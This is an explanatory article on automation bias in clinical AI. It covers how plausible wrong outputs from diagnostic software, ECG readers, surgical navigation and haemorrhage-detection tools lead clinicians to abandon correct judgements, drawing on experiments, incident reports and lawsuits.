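# When plausible but wrong AI advice contradicts a clinician's own judgement

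## What can happen when a clinician and an AI disagree

Clinical AI systems take in data about a patient and return a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommended treatment, which a clinician then accepts or rejects. They range from electrocardiograph software that prints a reading beside the heart trace to large language models that answer questions in prose. Clinicians make many mistakes without these systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors in outpatient care affect about 12 million American adults a year. Good AI advice could prevent some of those errors, but the advice is sometimes wrong, and a clinician who gives up a correct judgement to follow it makes a new error.

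In a hypothetical case, a 46-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath, with a sharp pain when she breathes in. She has a slight fever, and her chest X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of one lung. She got off a long flight five days ago. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lung, and is about to order the scan that would show it. Then the hospital's decision-support system estimates a 74% probability of pneumonia. Pneumonia would explain the fever and the shadow, and the doctor has seen a dozen cases of it this month. He prescribes antibiotics instead of ordering the scan and sends her home with an undiagnosed clot.

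This can happen even to a careful doctor. Pneumonia was a plausible error, meaning a wrong output close enough to a reasonable answer that a competent clinician would not immediately reject it.

### Terms and outcomes

This tendency to accept automated output in place of one's own checking and reasoning is called automation bias. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) defines it to include deferring to the system when independent judgement would have led to a different and correct conclusion, as the doctor above did. Acting on wrong advice is a commission error, while failing to notice or act because the system gave no prompt, such as a drug-interaction alert, is an omission error.

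A harmful switch is a change from a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing AI advice; some papers call it a negative consultation. A helpful switch is a change from an incorrect decision to a correct one. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. False confirmation occurs when the AI agrees with a clinician's mistake and so reinforces it. It is easy to miss because no disagreement prompts anyone to look again.

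| Clinician's first view | AI output | If the clinician holds | If the clinician switches | Cases per 1,000 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct decision, with support | No reason to switch | 765 |
| Right | Wrong | Correct decision, wrong advice resisted | Harmful switch | 85 |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Helpful switch | 135 |
| Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation, if both made the same mistake | One wrong answer replaces another, if the mistakes differed | 15 |

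Omission errors fit this table badly. A clinician who never looked, because nothing flashed, had no first view to abandon.

### A worked example

The last column of the table comes from an invented set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Working alone, the clinician is right in 850 of them and the AI in 900. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the clinician is right or wrong. Both are then right in 765 cases (0.85 × 0.90 × 1,000) and both wrong in 15. They disagree in the remaining 220, of which the AI is right in 135 and the clinician in 85.

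A clinician who always defers gains the 135 cases where the AI is right and loses the 85 where it is wrong, ending with 900 correct decisions, the same as the AI alone. A more selective clinician might switch in 60% of the cases where the AI is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. That gains 81 correct decisions and loses about 26, for a total of roughly 905, slightly better than either the clinician or the AI alone.

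In general, let *p* be the clinician's accuracy and *q* the AI's. Let *h* be the share of helpful opportunities in which the clinician switches, and *s* the share of harmful ones. With independent errors,

accuracy with advice = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *h* − *p* × (1 − *q*) × *s*

The second term counts the helpful switches and the third counts the harmful ones. Advice raises average accuracy whenever the second term is larger, which in the example means whenever *h* is more than about 0.63 of *s*. This condition is easy to meet. A clinician who followed wrong advice 70% of the time and right advice only 50% of the time would be very bad at judging when to defer, but would still get about 8 more cases right than without advice, because the AI is right in more of the disagreements than the clinician is.

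These figures assume for simplicity that the clinician and the AI make errors independently, but some cases are hard for everyone. If both were wrong in 60 cases instead of 15, they would disagree in only 130, with the AI right in 90 and the clinician in 40. Clinicians can also lead the AI into sharing their errors. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave language models 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* along with simulated clinician reasoning. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often, on average, than when they worked from the case alone. A doctor who includes a mistaken hunch when asking an AI for a second opinion is therefore somewhat less likely to get an independent one.

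*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language-model assistant's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted the assistant's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

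A hospital that looked only at the averages in that experiment would see a gain of almost 12 points but not the 23 reversals. In the invented example, the gain of 5.5 points is the net result of 81 patients who benefited and about 26 others whose clinician had the right answer and dropped it. Nobody can identify those 26 afterwards unless someone recorded the clinician's first view.

The averages also give every error equal weight. Suppose, as an extreme example, that every case involves deciding whether a patient needs a scan for a clot. Each of the 81 helpful switches spares a healthy patient an unnecessary scan, and each of the 26 harmful ones sends someone home with a clot. Accuracy would go up, but few hospitals would want the system. With these figures, the system does more harm than good once a harmful switch does more than about 3.2 times the damage that a helpful one prevents (81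 divided by 25.5). If the helpful switches are instead the ones that catch clots, weighting errors by severity makes the case for the system stronger than the raw count does.

### Why a plausible error is harder to catch than an absurd one

The breathless woman's doctor would have ignored the system and ordered the scan if its top answer had been a sprained ankle. Pneumonia was plausible, and rejecting it would have taken more work. A scan for a clot takes time, radiation and an injection of dye, and he had just seen a figure that made it look unnecessary. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found automation bias in single tasks where the advice was hard to verify, typically diagnosis, and linked it to the mental load of the decision. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, says that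 people tend to take the path of least mental effort, which often means accepting the output as it stands. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) linked less checking with more mistakes when prescribing with computer alerts.

Checking may not settle the matter either, because many wrong outputs fall within the range over which experts disagree. In radiotherapy, clinicians draw outlines around the tumour and the organs to be spared. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reports considerable differences between experts doing this by hand. In one cervical cancer study it cites, automatic outlines were closer to those of experienced oncologists than less experienced oncologists' outlines were. An automatic outline with a modest error looks like a colleague's work, and so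 does a mammogram rating that is one category off.

Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, describes a study by Moberg in which people using computer-aided detection showed no automation bias. Moberg attributed this partly to the computer's false alarms looking different from those human observers produce, so the observers could easily disregard them.

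According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. Trusting a reliable system is partly rational. In the invented example, the AI is right in 61% of the disagreements (135 of 220), so a clinician who knew nothing else about a case would do better to defer. But 61% is well below the AI's stated accuracy of 90%, which includes all the easy cases on which both agree. The stated figure therefore overstates how much weight the AI's answer deserves once the clinician has reached a different one.

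Nobody seems to have directly measured how much a clinician's resistance to wrong advice falls as the error becomes more plausible. No experiment turned up that gives clinicians wrong advice ranging from slightly off to absurd while keeping the rest of the case the same, though one may exist. Lopez's team graded bad suggestions by the harm they could do, but tested language models, not clinicians. Of the 21 model versions, 14 repeated a harmful step less often as its potential harm increased.

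The nearest evidence for clinicians comes from the dermatology experiment, in which Chanda and colleagues asked each physician to judge whether the cited sources supported the assistant's answer. Among decisions where the physician was initially right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 (92%) when they judged that no citation supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one did. This comparison rests on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign whether the citations seemed supportive. A physician already half persuaded by the wrong answer may have read the citations generously, and the instruction to rate them separately from the answer can only partly prevent this.

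### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who enters a chest-pain patient's data into a system she believes outperforms the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% likelihood for a condition that fits the history. She treats the patient for it, but the patient has a different condition, for which the treatment is dangerous. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the system may have felt to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. However, she saw the figure before she had settled on a diagnosis, and she might have made the same mistake without it.

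When an experiment presents the advice along with the case, researchers cannot tell which clinicians the advice misled. They can compare error rates between a group that saw wrong advice and a group that saw none, and the difference is the effect of the advice on the group as a whole. But some clinicians who answered wrongly would have done so without the advice, and a doubtful suggestion may have prompted others to look more closely at the case, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

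Researchers can instead record the clinician's judgement first, then show the advice, then record a final decision. This lets them count switches in both directions. Goddard considers these counts the clearest measure of automation bias because they compare decisions on the same case before and after the advice. Chanda's experiment used this design, usually on vignettes, which are written cases used in place of real patients. Psychologists who study advice-taking have long used a similar arrangement, in which a "judge" decides and an "advisor" only advises.

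Judgement-first studies, which ask clinicians for their own opinion before showing them the AI's, have their own drawbacks. Writing down an answer may commit clinicians to it. This is a form of anchoring, which means being pulled towards an opinion already formed or seen. Papers use the word both for clinicians who stick to their own view and for clinicians drawn to the AI's. These studies could therefore understate how often clinicians defer to the AI in practice, where its output is often on the screen before they have thought about the patient. The design is also poorly suited to studying omission errors, because asking for a first opinion makes clinicians examine the case themselves.

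Sánchez's description of well-calibrated reliance includes clinicians forming hypotheses before they consult the system, but Sánchez notes that nobody has shown that this pattern affects patient outcomes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. That result is an average, so by itself it doesn't show which order produces fewer harmful switches.

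### Aviation, and the first clinical reviews

Pilots had this problem before doctors did. According to Goddard, the term automation bias dates from 1999, when Skitka and colleagues used it to describe how students behaved in a laboratory flight simulation. Students with an unreliable automated aid made more errors than students with no aid on some tasks, and they often followed the aid even after the experimenters had told them it was not fully reliable. The commission and omission categories come from the same work. Two of Skitka's studies found more commission errors than omission errors, but a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues found omission errors in 55% of opportunities and no commission errors.

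Medical researchers came to this question late, and mostly by accident. They worried more about clinicians ignoring decision support than about clinicians believing it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted in their systematic review, *Automation bias*, that most studies showed better overall performance, but that the studies often missed the new errors such systems can introduce. The thesis version of the review started from 13,821 papers and kept 74, many of them from outside healthcare.

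Four of the clinical studies recorded answers both before and after the computer's help, so harmful switches could be counted. The lowest rate, the 6% that later papers often repeat, comes from a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues of two diagnostic programs, Quick Medical Reference and Iliad. Doctors who used them added the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and dropped it in 6%. Westbrook's group found harmful switches in 7% of cases, Berner's in about 8% (21 of 272) and McKibbon's in 11%. The clinicians in McKibbon's study used electronic information sources they had chosen themselves. A fair summary is roughly 6 to 11%, though these studies had other aims and reported the switches in passing, without a control group for them. A more recent experiment with pathologists found 7%.

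Goddard also pooled four studies that compared clinicians given wrong computer output with clinicians who worked without it. Three studies concerned electrocardiograms and one concerned nurses checking drug-infusion orders. Clinicians given wrong output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without it. The pooled estimate was a 26% higher risk of error with wrong output (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Because clinicians without the output were also wrong so often, most of the errors that followed wrong output would probably have happened anyway, and these data don't show which errors the output caused.

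The 6 to 11% figures are shares of all cases, including the many in which a harmful switch was impossible because the advice was right or the clinician was already wrong. They therefore understate how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. Goddard's own experiment allows a rough correction. Twenty-six British general practitioners wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients each, before and after receiving advice that was correct 70% of the time, with the wrong advice placed at random. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They made helpful switches in 13.1% of the 520 cases and harmful ones in 5.2%, or about 27 cases. The advice was wrong in only 156 cases, and the doctors would have been right beforehand in about half of those, or roughly 79. This means they made a harmful switch in about one in three of the cases where one was possible, close to what Chanda's team found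 among dermatology physicians 14 years later.

The same arithmetic for helpful switches gives about 68 out of 181, or 38%. If that is right, the general practitioners followed correct advice only slightly more readily than wrong advice, and most of their improvement came from the experimenter's decision to make the advice correct 70% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 26 participants and few harmful switches. But at these switching rates, the doctors would have ended up less accurate than they began if the advice had been wrong more than about half the time.

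## Wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs. The standard machine prints twelve traces, called leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles. It also prints measurements such as the heart rate and, usually, a line or two of diagnosis, for example "atrial fibrillation". Clinics have used these computer readings for decades, so ECGs provide some of the oldest evidence on how physicians respond to a wrong reading. This is also one of the few areas in which researchers have recorded what happened to the patients.

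### How the software produces a wrong reading

On a normal trace, each heartbeat begins with a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers (the atria) contract. A tall spike follows as the lower chambers contract. In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting, so the P waves disappear and the spikes come at irregular intervals. In a related condition, atrial flutter, the atria beat regularly but fast, at roughly 200 to 340 beats a minute.

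Traditional ECG software follows rules written by its designers. It measures the waves and the gaps between them, compares the results with fixed thresholds, and prints the labels whose criteria they meet. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, knew of no detailed published account of the rules for atrial fibrillation. They thought it likely that the software looks for irregularly spaced beats together with missing or disorganised P waves. Such programs cannot compare a trace with the patient's earlier ones or take the patient's condition into account, as the medical-education site Emergency Medicine Cases points out.

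Several harmless or unrelated conditions can meet the same criteria. The most common is an extra beat. If the atria fire early and the heart then pauses, the spacing between beats becomes irregular, and the early P wave may be small or hidden in the wave before it. Lindow's team re-examined 988 ECGs from Swedish primary care that the software had labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter. The fibrillation label was wrong on 62 of the 908 ECGs that received it, and 33 of those 62 showed a normal rhythm with extra atrial beats.

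The flutter label was wrong much more often, in 27 of 80 cases. In one case the patient had moved their left leg during the recording, and the software counted the resulting ripples as flutter waves. A careful reader could have caught the mistake, because the ripples did not appear in lead I, which measures the voltage between the two arms.

*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) shows a 78-year-old man's trace that software labelled atrial fibrillation, although it had P waves, each followed by a spike after a long delay. Another man's pacemaker rhythm was labelled atrial flutter. A Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* lists missed pacemaker signals, electrical noise and misidentified P waves among the main causes of wrong readings.

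Most of these errors are plausible. The heartbeat often really is irregular, and Lindow's team considered several of the false readings hard to detect. The software was also right on 91% of the 988 ECGs, so the doctors using it had good reason to trust it.

### Patients treated for a condition they did not have

The best-known study of the consequences is *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004). Bogun, Anh and colleagues reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 of the ECGs (19%), which came from 382 patients.

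For 92 of those 382 patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the error. As a result, 39 patients (10% of the 382, and about four in ten of the 92) received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. In 43 patients, the false reading led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes. That diagnosis is hard to overturn because a normal ECG the following month doesn't rule it out.

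Anticoagulants slow blood clotting. Patients with atrial fibrillation often need them because blood pools in the quivering atria, where it can form a clot that travels to the brain and causes a stroke. The drugs can also cause serious bleeding, which Lindow and colleagues put at 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year of treatment. A patient who takes them without having atrial fibrillation is exposed to this risk without the benefit that would justify it.

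In the Swedish study, 12 patients started anticoagulants because of a false reading. Lindow's team found no major bleeds in these patients' records, but that isn't reassuring, because at the rates above a group of 12 would be expected to have only about a third to a half of one major bleed in a year. Five of the 12 later received a correct diagnosis, at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. Other patients with false readings went to the emergency department, and one was referred for cardioversion, a procedure to reset the heart's rhythm.

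The Swedish doctors also left more errors uncorrected than Bogun's hospital physicians had. Of the 77 patients with a false reading whose records included the doctor's own interpretation, 36 (47%) had doctors who accepted the false reading. In another hospital study, by Bae and colleagues, the figure was about 15%. Lindow's team suggests that primary care doctors, who have to know a little about everything, cannot be expected to read ECGs as well as specialists.

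### Why physicians leave errors uncorrected

*Black Box Warning* cites Bogun's figures as evidence of automation bias, which is one possible explanation for an uncorrected printout. The physician may have formed a correct view and then given it up, may never have looked at the trace, or may have looked and would have made the same mistake without the printout. Bogun's team worked from medical records, which contain no first opinion to compare with the final one.

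The experiment in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai et al., 2003) helps to separate these explanations. Internal medicine residents read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's readings and one without. One group saw the readings for the first set, and the other group saw them for the second. Two cardiologists judged which computer readings were correct.

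| | Computer reading not shown | Computer reading shown |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' accuracy when the computer was right | 53% | 68% |
| Residents' accuracy when the computer was wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Residents' agreement with the wrong reading | 35% | 68% |

Seeing a wrong reading roughly doubled the rate at which residents agreed with it, which is good evidence that the printout persuaded some of them. But 35% agreed with the wrong reading without having seen it. About half of the agreement in the other group would therefore probably have happened anyway. The nine-point fall in accuracy was small enough to be chance, while the rise in agreement was not. (The last two figures in the right-hand column add up to more than 100%, so Tsai's team must have scored accuracy and agreement on different bases.)

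This makes Bogun's 24% harder to interpret. It is lower than the 35% of Tsai's residents who reached the computer's wrong answer unaided, so ordinary misreading could in principle account for all of it. The comparison is loose because the physicians and the ECGs were different. But nobody knows how often Bogun's physicians would have misread the same ECGs without the printouts, so we can't prove that the printouts persuaded them.

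Clinicians reading ECGs unaided often make mistakes. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* cites research by Breen and colleagues that found major errors in up to 33% of ECG interpretations. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians' initial readings matched on only 71% of the ECGs.

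The possibility that the physician never looked at the ECG is the hardest to test. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites Tsai's experiment as an example of clinicians who stop looking for confirming evidence, but the experiment measured the residents' answers, not how carefully they examined the traces, and it required them to read every ECG. Doctors in a busy clinic have no such requirement. Among the Swedish patients with false readings, 49% had come for a routine visit and only 3% for palpitations, so their doctors often had no particular reason to study the rhythm. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who caught the error every time. That suggests a lack of skill was part of the problem, although a doctor who asks for a second opinion probably already has doubts.

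These explanations call for different remedies. Hiding the printout until the physician has written down a reading could help someone who would otherwise be persuaded by it or not look at the trace, but it would not help someone who misreads the trace unaided. Lindow's team proposes that expert readers check the ECG again at the specialist service to which Sweden already refers every patient who starts an anticoagulant. This could work in all three situations.

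Counting uncorrected printouts can also miss some of the harm. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports an experiment in which 105 residents interpreted the same ECG and chose a treatment. Some copies carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia (a shortage of blood to part of the heart), and the others carried none. The two groups interpreted the ECG about equally well, but 30% of those with the false reading recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those without it. Even among residents who had themselves diagnosed ischaemia, the share recommending the procedure was 54% with the false reading and 25% without it, perhaps because the reading made them more confident. A review of the residents' written interpretations would have found no effect. The experiment used only one ECG, so the difference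 may be larger or smaller with others.

Hospitals may still have good reason to keep the printouts. In Tsai's experiment, a correct reading raised accuracy by 15 points and a wrong one lowered it by 9, so the printouts would help on average if more than about 38% of them were right. An earlier study by Hillson and colleagues, using simulated cases, found that computer readings made primary care physicians more accurate and cut their reading time by about a quarter. But when the cases included two wrong rhythm readings, only 24% of physicians corrected one and 10% the other. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) also found that computer suggestions improved accuracy overall, but that readers were substantially less accurate when they saw a single wrong suggestion. The readers' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right.

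### Newer software and machine-learning readers

Rule-based programs are still in use, and their error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Kraik and colleagues found a mistake in about 39% of readings from 526 patients. That is far above the Swedish figure of 9%, but it covers every type of abnormality, including those the software missed. The rate was 46% in patients aged 60 or over and 32% in younger patients.

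*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of corrections, covering 159,630 ECGs read at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports produced by a rule-based program. They deleted "anterior infarct", a sign of a past or present heart attack, from 44.6% of the reports that contained it. They also noticed and added some findings that the program had left out, most often a prolonged QT interval, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery.

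The share of reports that physicians changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu's team suggests that the software improved, and newer versions did need fewer changes. But the share would also fall if physicians had grown used to accepting the output. Without an independent expert reading of each ECG, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The count also includes any change of wording, so some edits may not have corrected anything important. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and the most senior group changed 28.4%, which only partly fits the idea that junior doctors defer more.

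Machine-learning programs learn patterns from large sets of labelled ECGs instead of following written thresholds. Chiu and colleagues cite evidence that their reports need fewer major edits than those of the rule-based program used at Cedars-Sinai. Recent tests give no general error rate, because each one covers a narrow task. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, the PMcardio app correctly identified all eight types of ECG in the test. Healthcare professionals identified atrial fibrillation 85.5% of the time and flutter 55.3%. Because the eight categories were clear-cut, the test gives little indication of how often the app would be wrong on the extra beats and noisy traces of an ordinary clinic.

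Some designers have addressed the older programs' weaknesses. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) describes a system that flags stretches of recording too noisy to interpret. This should prevent some errors like those caused by a moving leg, though it wouldn't help with a clean recording of extra beats. Clinicians can also override the system's output, but the Swedish doctors had the same option and almost half the time didn't use it.

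Other systems write out their reasoning. In *ECG-R1* (2026), four cardiologists gave one such system an average of 4.34 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.89 for a rival. A reader can check a written explanation, but it may also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, as the citations seem to have done in Chanda's dermatology experiment.

*Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) comes closest to testing how clinicians respond. Six cardiologists looked for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, first using ECGs alone and then with a machine-learning system's probability score and diagnosis. Their overall performance improved with the system's help, but this doesn't show how many times they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

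Nobody appears to have repeated Tsai's experiment with a machine-learning reader, comparing clinicians who saw wrong outputs with colleagues who saw no output. Physicians interviewed for *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* saw possible safety benefits but doubted that these would appear in everyday practice. The study recommends that evaluations track not only accuracy but also what happens after the reading, including referrals and further tests. Bogun's team did this for the older software by checking patients' records to see what followed the false readings.

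## Injuries and misdiagnoses reported from hospitals

Bogun's team could connect false ECG readings to needless anticoagulants because they had the patients' records. Few newer AI devices have had similar follow-up. Most public evidence that these devices have seriously harmed patients comes from incident reports, lawsuits and single case reports. Such sources can show that a device was in use when something went wrong, but they seldom show that its output caused the injury, and even less often that it led a clinician to abandon a correct judgement.

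In the United States, incident reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices and keeps a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Patients and clinicians can also report voluntarily.

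### A navigation system for sinus surgery

The sinuses lie within millimetres of the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. Surgeons usually reach them through the nostrils with an endoscope, a thin camera that cannot see through bone. A navigation system tracks the tip of the surgeon's instrument and shows its position on a scan, usually a CT scan taken before the operation. A pad near the patient's head produces a magnetic field, which the system uses to locate sensors on the instrument and on the patient. The surgeon touches points on the patient's face with a probe so that the software can align the scan with the patient's head.

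This position can be wrong if the instrument's calibration is off, the alignment is poor or the patient's sensor slips. The FDA summary for one such product, the TruDi Navigation System, as reproduced by Innolitics, specifies an accuracy of 2 mm, but that is a kind of average, so individual errors can be larger. A surgeon would notice an error of three centimetres at once, but a three-millimetre error is harder to spot because the tip still appears inside the sinus, about where the surgeon expects it. The bone between the deepest sinus and the carotid artery can be less than a millimetre thick. Surgeons can test the system by touching a landmark they can see through the endoscope, but that doesn't guarantee the same accuracy deeper in.

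In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, a surgical navigation system it had sold for about three years. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters special report from February 2026, describes what followed. Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received such reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull, and in another the fluid that surrounds the brain leaked from the patient's nose.

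Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. The figures do not include the number of operations, so some of the increase could reflect wider use. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and publicity can prompt more.

Calibration faults are another possible explanation. RegDataLab (2021), which republishes FDA data, lists a recall of 1,543 TruDi suction instruments that had left the factory wrongly calibrated. The recall began in November 2021, weeks after Acclarent had promoted the AI features on Twitter. The recall notice warned of damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error". Any reports about those instruments would have come after the AI was introduced, whether or not the AI had anything to do with them. ConsumerRecallsUSA's *Acclarent, Inc. recalls TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle*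 describes a similar recall from around 2020, before Acclarent added the AI, of instruments whose calibration made the screen show the tip at the wrong angle.

A third recall began in September 2023 and involved a curette, a scraping instrument, used with a particular version of the TruDi software. The California Department of Public Health says the reason was that the tip's position on the screen did not match its real position, which could lead to a fluid leak, impaired vision or damage to the skull base. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the recall as still open. These recalls are better evidence than the incident reports because each time the manufacturer acknowledged that the display could be wrong, but the stated reasons do not mention machine learning.

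It is also unclear how machine learning could have made the system show the instrument's tip in the wrong place. According to an Acclarent post quoted by Reuters, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. By that description, it analyses the map, while the sensors locate the instrument. It could still mislead a surgeon by mislabelling a structure or drawing a path too close to an artery, but that would be a different fault.

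### The two Texas lawsuits

Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations have sued in Texas. Both had a sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Erin Ralph had hers in June 2022. She alleges in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, that the operation injured a carotid artery, and that the resulting clot caused a stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain. Donna Fernihough had her operation in May 2023. She alleges that a carotid artery burst and she had a stroke the same day. She also alleges that Acclarent had accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, and that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems.

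Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, partly because a court order keeps the supporting records confidential. Both cases were still open in February 2026, and there seem to be no reports of a ruling since.

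The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two injuries are not independent evidence about the device. He had also been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014, so unfamiliarity with the product is unlikely to explain the injuries.

Even if everything in Ralph's lawsuit is true, it may not describe a harmful switch. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery. If so, he had no correct view of his position to give up. He was relying on the screen for something he could not see himself, so he would have needed another way to check his position, and a rule to trust his own judgement over the machine's would not have helped.

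### A stroke that software flagged as a bleed

*FDA Review of Radiologic AI Algorithms* (Zhang, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which an FDA-cleared algorithm flagged a finding on a patient's scan as a haemorrhage inside the skull. The patient's final diagnosis was an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain.

A blocked vessel in the brain and a brain haemorrhage can both begin with sudden weakness or slurred speech, but they need opposite treatment. For a blocked vessel, doctors try to restore blood flow by dissolving the clot with a drug or pulling it out. The drug can make a haemorrhage much worse, so doctors have to rule out bleeding before they give it. For a haemorrhage, they try to stop the bleeding. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) lists reversing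 any anticoagulants, a neurosurgical evaluation and planning for intensive care among the steps that may follow. A doctor who believed a false haemorrhage flag could withhold the clot-dissolving drug until it was too late to help, or reverse an anticoagulant the patient needed.

The abstract by Zhang and colleagues reports the algorithm's error and the final diagnosis, but no wrong treatment or injury. The case shows that a cleared product can make this mistake, but it is weaker evidence of harm than its frequent use as a cautionary tale might suggest.

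AI software can mistake calcium deposits and some of the streaks that dense bone produces for fresh blood, because all of them look bright on a CT scan. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025), 16 of 46 false alarms came from calcification, nine from these streaks and seven from tumours. Recent surgery can also cause false alarms. *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* (2023) describes a 69-year-old man whose scan the software wrongly flagged after surgeons had removed a pituitary tumour.

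### Who is right when the software and the radiologist disagree

*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (2021) compared the software's results with the initial radiology reports for 4,946 emergency head scans from 18 hospitals. The two disagreed on 162 scans, and a neuroradiologist then decided which was right. The study gives exact counts for the real haemorrhages, but the false-alarm counts in the table are estimates based on its percentages.

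| Disagreement | Haemorrhage present | No haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a bleed, radiology report did not | 29 | about 90 |
| Radiology report described a bleed, software did not flag one | 33 | about 10 |

The radiology report was right in roughly three-quarters of the disagreements (about 123 of 162). In the invented example at the start, by contrast, the AI was right more often than the clinician when they disagreed. A doctor who always deferred to this software would have made many more mistakes than one who always followed the radiology report.

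But ignoring the software would also have been a mistake, because about one in four of its disputed flags was a real haemorrhage that the report had missed. Of the haemorrhages missed in the reports, 85% were on scans taken outside regular working hours. Checking a flag takes little time and a missed haemorrhage can kill, so someone should look again at every disputed flag, even though most will be wrong.

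There is some evidence that radiologists reject false alarms well. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), the software falsely reported a haemorrhage in 12.65% of scans without one, and the radiologists in 0.17%. If the radiologists saw the software's result for each scan, as the title implies, they accepted at most about one in 75 of its false alarms. They also missed 12 haemorrhages that the software had detected, which would be under-reliance if they had seen its results. They found all 45 haemorrhages that the software missed.

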